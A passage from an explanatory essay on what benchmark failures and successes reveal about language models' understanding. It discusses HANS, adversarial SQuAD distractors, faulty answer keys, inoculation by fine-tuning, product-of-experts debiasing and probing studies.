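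As in the invented example, questions with wrong reference answers are especially likely to be kept when questions are chosen because models fail them, and expert review did not catch all of them. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer had been wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

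A test set made of examples a model fails can also collect examples with wrong answer keys. Their share grows as models improve, because the models make fewer real errors while the mistakes in the answer key remain. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined 32 apparent errors on CMT-Benchmark, a set of expert-written physics problems, and attributed 30 to the benchmark and two to the model. A new test made from those 32 questions would have consisted almost entirely of faulty items.

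Some researchers now treat failure by every model as a sign that the test item may be faulty. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) excludes such items from its statistical analysis. It examines 27 items on which every generative model tested disagreed with the reference answer, and finds that several were mislabelled. In one mathematics item, all four reference answers miscopied the problem, while the answer marked as worse copied it correctly.

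Another approach is to check which models fail. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) rates each question by how many leading models answer it correctly and by whether stronger models succeed where weaker ones fail. A question with a wrong reference answer may look very hard by the first measure, but it will usually score poorly on the second, because stronger models are no more likely than weaker ones to give that wrong answer.

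## What failure on these tests shows

A model can fail a question that it understands because the answer key is wrong, or for several other reasons. These reasons all bear on claim (5), that a model does not understand if it fails on a test set where shortcuts mislead. BERT's near-zero scores on parts of HANS strongly support this claim only if little else could have produced them.

### Competence and performance

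Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does under particular conditions. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for human speakers, and Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that comparisons between people and machines need it too. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" and has made a slip. Counting errors alone cannot distinguish that slip from a failure caused by missing knowledge, such as the same speaker being unable to follow a conversation in Mandarin.

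Psychologists distinguish a lack of understanding from other causes of failure by removing the suspected obstacle. Babies drop their toys as if they did not expect them to fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they did expect objects to fall. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which suggests that the vocal tract was probably not the main obstacle.

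Firestone recommends three ways to compare people and machines fairly: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. The second way can be applied to image-recognition networks that have to choose from a fixed list of labels. Some of these networks label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But when people had to choose from the same list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

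Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, mentions a standing criticism of the distinction between competence and performance, that no result can refute a claim of competence because its defenders can always blame the test conditions. Nim's case suggests that defenders should have to name the obstacle, so that somebody can remove it and repeat the test. Some machine failures still count against competence by this standard. Firestone describes nine image networks that learned to recognise whether one shape enclosed another but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People given the same two answers to choose from find the second task trivial.

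Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that researchers almost always use the distinction between performance and competence to question a language model's successes, and rarely consider that a model may have failed despite being competent.

A failure is weaker evidence against understanding when bad test conditions could also have caused it. In the earlier likelihood calculation, a system that understands text had a 20% chance of failing the anti-biased test, and one that uses the known shortcut had a 95% chance. With even prior odds, a failure lowered the probability of understanding from 50% to about 17%. If bad test conditions raise the 20% to 60%, the same failure lowers it only to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95), or about 39%.

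### When the training data allowed the shortcut

A model may fail because its training examples never gave it a reason to prefer the intended rule. Potts (2020), in *Adversarial testing*, another set of Stanford slides, illustrates this with a logic puzzle. A learner has to work out what an unknown connective between two statements, *p* and *q*, means, and sees only two of the four possible cases:

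| *p* | *q* | What the learner sees | "If *p* then *q*" | "*p* or *q*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | (missing) | false | true |
| false | true | true | true | true |
| false | false | (missing) | true | false |

Both meanings fit what the learner has seen, but they differ on both missing cases. A learner who chooses the wrong meaning will fail any test on those cases without having made a mistake in reasoning.

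In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) call a test fair only if the training data are sufficient to support the generalisation it requires. They built artificial NLI datasets that provably meet this condition. Standard neural networks still failed on them, so a lack of training data can't explain every failure. Only networks designed for the task, which combined the premise and the hypothesis, scored highly, and even those made errors.

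McCoy and colleagues conclude that the models failed on HANS largely because their training data, MNLI, contained too little evidence against the shortcut rules. They note that MNLI must contain some such evidence, because SPINN, which receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence, did slightly better than ESIM after training on the same examples.

This explanation defends a type of model better than it defends any particular trained model. English speakers who never learned Mandarin have also lacked the right data, but they still do not understand Mandarin. Similarly, if BERT did not learn from MNLI that "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", then the fine-tuned BERT still gets this wrong, even if BERT could have learned to get it right. A gap in the training data therefore does not undermine (5) for the model tested, only the further conclusion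 that models of that type cannot understand.

### When the model has information that it does not use

BERT's errors on those swapped sentences are odd because other tests suggest that it can tell subjects from objects. In an agreement test, a model has to fill a gap with the verb form that matches the subject, such as "are" in "The doctors that the lawyer admires ___ tall". *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) found that BERT did very well on such tests. It did well even on sentences whose content words other researchers had replaced with random ones, so that a model could not infer the answer from the meaning. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) extended the tests to 26 languages and four kinds of agreement, and BERT filled 94.3% of the gaps correctly.

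Yet the copy of BERT that McCoy and colleagues first tested got none of the subject-object swaps right. They doubt that fine-tuning erased BERT's grammatical information, since MNLI is tiny compared with the text BERT was pretrained on. They think BERT had the information, but that the examples in MNLI did not make clear how it bears on entailment.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which researchers could observe something similar inside a network. The network was learning modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It had already formed a general method for solving the problems but still scored poorly on the test, because answers it had memorised earlier in training interfered with that method. Its test accuracy improved once further training had removed the memorised answers.

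The comparison with BERT is incomplete, because the agreement tests show only that BERT had one of the abilities needed for correct inference. Nobody found that it also had a complete method for judging entailment, suppressed by a shortcut. NLI is supposed to measure the ability to decide what follows from a sentence. The swaps are good evidence that this copy of BERT did not use the grammatical distinction between subject and object for that, though they are no evidence that it lacked the distinction.

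### When people and models get different instructions

*Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022) tested eight language models on sentences with one clause inside another. In "The doctors that the cyclist visits are old", the verb "visits" has to match "cyclist". In short sentences of this kind, the models chose the right verb form almost every time. With three extra words, as in "The doctors that the cyclist by the trees visits are old", their accuracy fell below chance. The paper concluded that the models' handling of grammar was brittle compared with people's.

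Lampinen noticed that the people in the comparison had practised on 40 trials and received feedback after every answer, while the models had seen only the beginning of each test sentence. To even this out, he gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, two or eight grammatical sentences before each test sentence, using different nouns and verbs. Without the extra sentences, Chinchilla also did worse than chance in two of the difficult conditions. With two, it made fewer errors than people in every condition, and with eight, its error rate was below 10% in all of them.

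The improvement can't be explained by Chinchilla being stronger than the models in the original comparison, because Chinchilla failed without the examples. Even eight examples without nested clauses, the structure that makes the test difficult, brought its error rate in the hardest condition well below the human rate. Lampinen suggests that the examples mainly showed the model what sort of text it was continuing. The internet is full of careless grammar and jokes about bad grammar, so a model trained to continue such text wouldn't necessarily continue a bare fragment as if it were part of a grammar test.

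The comparison is still imperfect, because the people read Italian and looked for grammatical errors, whereas the models read English and chose the next verb. Lampinen also cites later work in which models had to work out what properties a thing inherits from its category. Examples helped there too, but the models remained less robust than people.

A model can also have an ability but fail a test of it because of how the question is asked. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments by Hu and Frank (2024) with pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Researchers can ask a model which sentence is better, or check which one it assigns a higher probability. Models often do better with the second method, because the first also requires an explicit judgement about grammar.

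A model may also fail because it needs more computation than the test allows. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing as many times as the researchers choose before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks in jars, where the maker "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". It preferred "jars" after a few repetitions but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Nobody had retrained it in between, so its first answer did not show the limit of its ability.

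These explanations apply mainly to models that answer from a prompt. They are less plausible for BERT on HANS, because BERT had already been trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled NLI examples and needed little further explanation of the task.

### When the items are hard for people too

People may also struggle with a test that a model fails, though researchers often assume they would pass. Lampinen reanalysed the human data for the nested sentences and found that participants were not clearly better than chance when they first saw the hardest structures after training. They may have improved with practice, but there were only 55 participants, each saw the key structure only five times, and the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for comparing machines with an inflated picture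 of human ability.

The pattern of a model's errors is often more informative than its score. A hard or mislabelled item can produce a wrong answer, but it doesn't usually explain why a model keeps giving the wrong answer that a shortcut predicts. Difficulty alone explains little about the models' errors on HANS, because those errors followed the shortcut rules and the crowdworkers' errors did not.

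### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed an experiment to find out whether a failure comes from the training data or from the model. They take a model that has learned from the original dataset and fine-tune it briefly on a small number of challenge examples, much as a vaccine exposes a patient to a little of a pathogen. They then measure its accuracy on held-out examples from both the original dataset and the challenge set. Three results are of particular interest:

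1. The model now does well on both. The original training data probably lacked examples of this kind, and the model could learn from them once it had some.
2. Neither score changes. The model could not adapt even after some exposure, which points to a weakness in its design.
3. Accuracy on the original test falls, whatever happens on the challenge set. The two datasets conflict in some way, for instance because one has a dataset bias that the other lacks.

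Liu and colleagues tried this with ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model on five "stress tests" that Naik and colleagues made in 2018, mostly by altering MNLI examples.

| Stress test | What the examples contain | Gap to MNLI after inoculation | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis | closes | holds |
| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis | closes | holds |
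| Spelling errors | a misspelt word | remains | holds |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times at the end of the premise | remains | holds |
| Numerical reasoning | sentences with quantities to compare | closes | falls |

ESIM closed over 90% of the gap on the word overlap and negation tests with 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set. Liu and colleagues conclude that these tests exposed easily repaired gaps in the data. But every altered hypothesis in the negation test ends with the same meaningless phrase, so a model could learn to ignore that phrase without learning anything about negation in general. Rapid recovery shows that a failure was shallow, but the model may still not reason as intended.

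The numerical test had a dataset bias of its own. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules would score over 80% on it. For instance, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. ESIM closed the whole performance gap after training on 100 examples, and it is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few. Learning the bias also made the models worse on MNLI.

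The method is also of little use when most examples in a challenge set have the same label, since the model may simply learn to give that label. A failure to improve may mean only that a few hundred examples were not enough.

Later work has found the third result in stronger models. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) inoculated RoBERTa-large with 100 to 300 altered examples from an inference task whose premises are tables. The model's accuracy rose on altered examples with changed labels but fell on the original test sets. A model that had learned the intended reasoning should have done well on both.

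### Distractor sentences in SQuAD

Researchers also use a model's failure on these tests as evidence about language models in general. The most prominent example is a test Jia and Liang published in 2017. It uses SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions, each answered by a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Jia and Liang give the paragraph one extra sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

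For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", they proceed as follows:

1. A program changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list of 26 types. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
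3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the right answer.

The sentence goes at the end of the paragraph. In the version called AddSent, the program tries every approved sentence on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent adds a randomly chosen approved sentence, so it avoids the objection that the test selects for one model's errors.

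The score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer and the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer. If the correct answer is "John Elway" and a model answers "quarterback John Elway", these shares are 2/3 and 1, and F1 is 0.8, usually written as 80.

Across 16 models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on AddSent. In 96.6% of the failures that Jia and Liang analysed, the model took its answer from the added sentence. The models also failed less often when the question was short. This is what we would expect if the models look for matching words, because changing one word in a short question leaves few words for the added sentence to share with it.

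People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5 on AddSent. But AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of each question, so it also counts ordinary mistakes. On AddOneSent, people scored 89.2. Only 27.3% of their wrong answers on AddSent came from the added sentence. That contrast with the models makes it hard to blame the models' failures on confusing test items.

Retraining did not settle whether the training data caused the failures. Jia and Liang retrained one model, BiDAF, on examples with uncorrected distractors, and its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractors to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, against 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BiDAF on 400 adversarial examples,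 which closed over 60% of the gap between its ordinary and adversarial scores but lowered its accuracy on ordinary SQuAD. They suspect that it learned the same shortcuts.

### From one model to all models

Even in 2017, a failure did not always carry over from one model to another. Jia and Liang also built ten-word strings, usually gibberish, by searching for the words that most disrupted a given model. Strings designed against Match-LSTM reduced its F1 to 7.6, but BiDAF still scored 57.1 on them. The grammatical distractors carried over better, as those chosen against Match-LSTM reduced its F1 to 27.3 and BiDAF's to 40.3.

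None of the 16 models had gone through the large-scale pretraining that became standard a year later. Bowman compares ReasoNet, the best of the 16 on ordinary SQuAD, with two pretrained models that other researchers tested on the same data. The last row adds Jia and Liang's human scores.

| | Year | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (several copies combined) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
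| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| People | 2017 | 93 | 80 | 89 |

In two years, scores on the two adversarial sets rose from 39 to 69 and from 50 to 77, roughly halving the gap to a perfect score. Ordinary SQuAD scores rose by only eight points, so most of this gain came from greater resistance to distractors. The models of 2019 still had the same weakness in a milder form, since XLNet lost 12 points when a random distractor was added, while people lost about three.

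Papers kept citing the 2017 result as if it still applied. Bowman's main example is Linzen's 2020 paper, which cited it to support a claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably on unfamiliar data. Bowman calls this underclaiming, which means implying that the best systems are less capable than they are.

Careful analysis also takes time, so its findings can be out of date when they are published. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained models at a major conference in 2021. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. A reader of that literature would be comparing the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. The difference between old and new models can be large. On SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd schemas, which test whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than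 chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

Bowman's concern is partly practical. Stressing a system's failures to discourage companies from using it carelessly may backfire. A company that can see the system working has little reason to trust researchers who say it doesn't understand language, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about its harms. Society also needs a realistic picture of what current systems can do to prepare for the effects of stronger ones.

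The opposing worry is that inflated claims can lead companies to deploy unreliable systems where errors do serious damage. The failures on HANS and SQuAD were a needed correction to such claims. Bowman agrees, citing a 2018 paper that claimed human parity in machine translation and greatly overstated what its system could do. But he does not think understating abilities is a remedy. He asks authors who report a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

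He does not propose the same rule for successes, because developers deliberately carry successes over from one generation of models to the next and try to eliminate failures. An old failure can therefore remain good evidence for premise (1), that high accuracy on standard tests is possible with shortcuts, long after it has stopped being evidence about current models. Researchers have to rerun the test to learn whether current models still fail.

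*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested models with a harder kind of distractor. Its questions require combining facts from several places, and its fake paragraphs offer a plausible but wrong chain of facts. With four such paragraphs, GPT-4's F1 on a sample of 250 questions fell from 91.1 to 77.0. GPT-4 was the best model available to the researchers and was less affected by the distractors than the others they tested, but it is now several generations old.

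## What success on these tests shows

Premise (3) of the argument is that a model which succeeds where shortcuts fail must be using the intended reasoning. Since 2019, researchers have raised many models' scores on HANS by adding training examples, changing the training method, or starting from a stronger network. Because the researchers know what they changed, these models are useful for checking what a higher score reflects.

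### Retraining on HANS-like examples

McCoy and colleagues tried the most direct way to raise scores on HANS, which is to train on similar examples. They generated 30,000 new examples from HANS's 30 templates, without repeating any from HANS itself. They added these to MNLI's training set, increasing its size by about 8%, and retrained their four models. Three then did very well on HANS, but the Decomposable Attention model, which doesn't use word order, still did poorly on the sentence types that depend on it. On MNLI itself, BERT and ESIM gained 0.3 points each, while SPINN lost about three and Decomposable Attention about six.

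The result shows that three of the networks can learn to separate these sentences, so their designs did not cause their earlier failures. It is poor evidence of reasoning, because a model could score 100% by learning to recognise 30 templates and the label for each.

To test whether BERT could generalize beyond the added training examples, McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of them and tested BERT on those. It did well on sentences that open with an adverb, where "Certainly the lawyers resigned" entails "The lawyers resigned" but "Probably the lawyers resigned" does not. The other added examples had apparently taught BERT that a sentence doesn't always entail the clauses it contains, and BERT applied this correctly to adverbs.

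After training on MNLI plus the added examples, BERT got 0% of entailed passives right, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor", which entails "The actor advised the lawyer". After training on MNLI alone, it had scored 95% on the group of entailed pairs that includes them. The added examples contained many passives labelled "non-entailment", and McCoy and colleagues think BERT may have learned that a passive premise always means "non-entailment". This shortcut gives the right answer for every non-entailed passive in HANS, so on those pairs BERT would seem to have improved at grammar.

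Retraining BERT on HANS-like examples also improved its accuracy on comparatives from another research group's dataset. The improvement was large on short sentences and modest on long ones, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short. HANS has no comparatives and uses a different vocabulary, so memorised templates can't explain the gain. But BERT may not have learned what "more" means. In one pair, the premise is that a certain cat "is not more nasty than" a certain dog, and the hypothesis swaps the two animals. A model could reject this hypothesis by applying a rule that two nouns can't swap places in an active sentence.

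Success on the same templates shows only that the training data had a gap. Success on adverbs and comparatives shows that some of what the model learned carried over, but the failure on passives shows that the same training can also teach the model a new shortcut.

### Debiasing by product of experts

Debiasing methods keep the original training examples and change how much a model learns from each one. In the method called product of experts, researchers first train a bias model, which they restrict so that it can learn little except shortcuts. It might see only the hypothesis, for instance. They then train the main model on the two models' combined prediction,

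softmax(log p_b + log p_m),

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the bias model and the main model give to each label. The formula multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the basic version only the main model's weights change at this stage, and afterwards researchers discard the bias model and test the main model alone.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* gives the example of the premise "A person is sleeping" and the hypothesis "Nobody is sleeping". A model that sees only the hypothesis can label this pair "contradiction" from the word "nobody" alone. But the same hypothesis follows from the premise "Everyone is awake", so there the cue is misleading. This bias model might, for example, give "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 in both cases and each of the other labels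 0.05.

Each training step raises the correct label's score in proportion to 1 minus that label's current probability. This difference is the "push" in the table. The table's numbers are invented, and its probabilities are those of the correct label.

| Premise | Correct label | Bias model | Main model | Combined | Push, ordinary training | Push, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
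| A person is sleeping | contradiction | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Everyone is awake | entailment | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Everyone is awake (later) | entailment | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

At the start, the main model gives each label a probability of one third, so ordinary training updates it equally strongly on both pairs. With product of experts, the main model learns little from the first pair, because the bias model already predicts the answer, and a lot from the pair where the cue misleads. In the last row, the main model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly between the other labels. The combined probability of the right answer is still below one half, so training continues to adjust the main model.

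Reweighting, a simpler method, multiplies each example's training loss by 1 minus the bias model's probability for the correct label. Here the weights are 0.10 and 0.95, so the misleading pair counts 9.5 times as much as the other. A variant called debiased focal loss raises these weights to a power γ, and a larger γ strengthens the debiasing.

Both methods seem to require that someone already knows the bias. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, avoided this by using a very small network as the bias model, with 4 million weights compared with BERT's 110 million, on the theory that a weak learner picks up the easy patterns first. They fine-tuned it on MNLI and read 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. The small network had learned the two best-known shortcuts without being told about them. In 43% of these examples it had predicted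 "contradiction" for a hypothesis with a negation, and in another 43% it had predicted "entailment" for sentences with many words in common.

### Scores on the non-entailed HANS pairs

Sanh and colleagues then trained BERT with this small network as the bias model. They also tried adding the ordinary training loss to the product-of-experts loss. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six runs. Its last column is the average of the two before it.

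| Training of BERT | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 62.4 |
| Product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 68.8 |
| Both losses | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 67.9 |

Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs doubled, but a drop in accuracy on the entailed pairs offset more than half of that gain, and the overall score rose by only about six points. The benefit was much smaller on SQuAD with distractor sentences, where the better of the two debiased versions of BERT scored 56.8 F1 on AddSent, compared with 54.0 for the original.

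The trade-off became extreme when Sanh and colleagues used a larger bias model, with 41 million weights. The main model then got 97% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 3% of the entailed ones, and its accuracy on MNLI fell to 28%. It would have ranked as the most robust model if it had been tested only on the non-entailed pairs, where the shortcut fails.

Sanh and colleagues explain that a stronger bias model is confidently right about most of the training set, which leaves the main model little to learn from. The formula also allows a more specific failure. Training pushes the combined prediction towards the real frequency of each label, so the main model's ideal output is that frequency divided by the bias model's probability, then rescaled:

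p_m(label) ∝ p(label) / p_b(label).

In MNLI, 89% of the pairs with complete word overlap are entailed. Suppose a main model can detect overlap but cannot otherwise tell these pairs apart. If the bias model also gives "entailment" a probability of 89%, the main model's ideal output is an even split. If the bias model is overconfident and gives it 99%, the ratio of entailment to non-entailment becomes 0.89/0.99 to 0.11/0.01, or about 0.9 to 11, so the main model gives "entailment" a probability of about 8%. It would then label every pair in HANS as non-entailment, and get every non-entailed pair right by using the overlap cue in reverse.

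For this reason, a high score on the anti-biased half of a test supports premise (3) only if the score on the other half holds up as well. It held up fairly well in a comparison by Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) in *UNMASK*. They trained the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI three times each. Their bias model took as input surface cues that a language model had helped to find, nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table's three middle columns cover only the non-entailed pairs.

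| Model and training | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 52.4 |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3 | 15.3 | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 88.4 | 36.4 | 52.0 | 78.0 |
| RoBERTa, cues erased | 94.9 | 59.3 | 63.1 | 71.6 |

By these figures, BERT's average accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from about 5% to 33%, while its accuracy on the entailed pairs fell only from about 99% to 95%. If BERT had only become more likely to say "non-entailment" in general, its accuracy on the entailed pairs would have fallen much further, so it must have become better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The last row, where the researchers deleted the parts of RoBERTa's internal representation that encoded the cues, is closer to the extreme case above. RoBERTa had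 the best scores on all three groups of non-entailed pairs, but it also rejected many entailed ones, and its overall score was lower than after ordinary training.

The choice of network mattered more than debiasing. On the overlap pairs, RoBERTa with ordinary training scored 26 points higher than debiased BERT. All the models scored lowest on the subsequence pairs, and no method raised RoBERTa's score on them to 50% without lowering its overall score.

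Other results from 2026 are similar. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compared several methods on HANS. Product of experts did far better than the rest when its bias model used features designed for HANS's own rules, but it still scored only 69.8%, and 38.7% on the worst of the six parts. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned newer models on a small part of MNLI, with general statements about the task as an additional training signal. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 39.2% to 47.5% for a LLaMA model and from 45.1% to 50.3% for a Qwen model, with little change on MNLI. Both models were still wrong on about half of these pairs, which linguists almost always judge correctly.

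### What debiased models encode

If debiasing taught a model to rely on better evidence, one might expect the old cue to fade from its internal representations. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested this in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* using probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on these representations to see what information can be read from them.

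The probes were linear classifiers that took BERT's representation of a sentence pair as input. One predicted whether all the words of the hypothesis occurred in the premise, another whether the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise, and a third whether the hypothesis contained negative words such as "nobody". Exactly half the pairs in each probing dataset had the property, so a probe could not succeed by favouring one answer.

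A probe's accuracy can mislead, because with enough examples it may learn the property for itself from representations that encode it badly. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured compression,

C = L_unif / L_online.

L_unif is the number of bits needed to send someone all the correct answers without using a probe, which is one bit for each yes-or-no answer. L_online is the number needed when sender and receiver train the same probe on the answers sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next batch. An answer to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a probe that quickly learns to predict the correct answers confidently greatly reduces the total. For 10,000 pairs, a compression of 3.2 means the answers take about 3,100 bits instead of 10,000, and a compression of 4.9 means they take about 2,000.

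The table shows some results for models trained on MNLI. Each HANS column gives accuracy on the non-entailed pairs that match the probe next to it.

| BERT model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
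| Product of experts, known bias | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Product of experts, small bias model | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Focal loss, small bias model | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |
| Focal loss, both models trained together | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning already made the overlap cue much easier to extract, and it was easier still to extract from all eight debiased models in the full comparison. It was easiest to extract from the model that did best on the subsequence pairs. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the focal loss by raising γ from 1 to 4, compression rose. This is better evidence of a causal link than a comparison between methods, since only one setting changed.

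The link between robustness and extractability across models is less certain. Mendelson and Belinkov calculated the correlation for seven combinations of dataset and bias. It was positive in six and ranged from −0.26 to 0.76, but each calculation used so few models (six to eight) that none of the correlations is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In one exception, on SNLI, a debiasing method raised accuracy on the overlap pairs from 48.4% to 62.0% while compression, the measure of extractability, fell from 4.6 to 4.2.

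Debiased models encoded clearly more information than ordinary fine-tuned BERT about the cue that debiasing was supposed to discourage them from using. Probes for nine other properties, including tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, showed little difference. This gives little support to the idea that debiased models score better because they encode more information about language in general.

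### Whether a model must notice a cue to discount it

Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that these debiasing methods make a model's predictions less biased without making its representations unbiased. They add that extractable bias is not necessarily bad. For example, their negation probe cannot distinguish a crude detector of negative words from a finer representation of how negation affects a sentence, and the finer representation would help a model generalise.

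A stronger version of this reply is that some cues are part of the evidence for the correct answer. To see that "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", a reader has to notice that both sentences describe the same people and the same action, but with the roles switched. A probe would easily detect word overlap in a model that did this well, even if the model had learned not to treat overlap as a sign of entailment.

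In product of experts, the main model's ideal output depends on the bias model's probabilities, so the main model almost unavoidably has to detect whatever the bias model reacts to in order to compensate for it.

The reply is a convincing defence of debiased models against the charge that they are still biased, but it doesn't support premise (3). A model that weighs the cue properly and a model that uses it in reverse both need to represent it, so high compression is consistent with either. The probe shows that the information is available to the rest of the network but not what the network does with it.

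### From a known shortcut to a hidden one

A debiased model may also stop using the known cue and start using another. Nobody can list all the cues in real data, so Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six datasets in which every cue was known (*When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*). Each dataset contained two planted cues that were independent of each other and of the intended reasoning. The debiasing method received information about one cue, and the other represented an unnoticed bias.

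One dataset tests synonyms and antonyms. For example, "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness". For the known cue, the researchers replaced "hate" with "like" in some entailed pairs and with "love" in some non-entailed ones. For the hidden cue, they added a short phrase such as "what we think" to each sentence, and the two phrases in a pair matched only if the answer was "entailment". The other English datasets test "and" and "or" in lists of names, and pronouns that take common sense to interpret, as in "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders".

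The table compares ordinary BERT with BERT trained with product of experts. It shows how often each model's answer agreed with the label that a cue pointed to, where 0.5 means the cue had no influence and 1 means the model always followed it. The last column gives accuracy on examples without either cue, where guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Follows known cue | Follows hidden cue | Accuracy without cues |
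|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 70.1% |
| "And" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 100% → 93.8% |
| Pronouns | 0.92 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 50.6% |

Debiasing worked perfectly by the usual standard, because the known cue no longer affected the answers. But the models relied more on the hidden cue in all three tasks, and in two of them they followed it every time. The pronoun task is the clearest case against premise (3), because BERT stopped using the known cue but still resolved pronouns no better than chance. Results were similar with reweighting and with the stronger DeBERTa-large in place of BERT.

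When the hidden cue was removed, leaving the known cue as the only shortcut in the data, debiased BERT did not rely on the known cue but still scored only 52.8% on the pronouns. Debiasing removes the benefit of using an easy rule, but it can't give a model an ability that the model is unable to learn from the examples. Ravichander and colleagues therefore recommend debiasing only where the model is able to learn the intended task.

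These artificial datasets contain strong cues that a model would find quickly, whereas real datasets may contain none as useful once the main shortcut is gone. Still, the experiment affects how much evidence a pass provides. The earlier illustration assumed that a model relying on a shortcut had a one in ten chance of relying on an unforeseen one, which gave a likelihood ratio of about 7. If debiasing raised that chance to one in two, the ratio would drop to about 2. The same score on HANS would then be weaker evidence of understanding for a model that was trained to avoid HANS's shortcuts than for one that was not.

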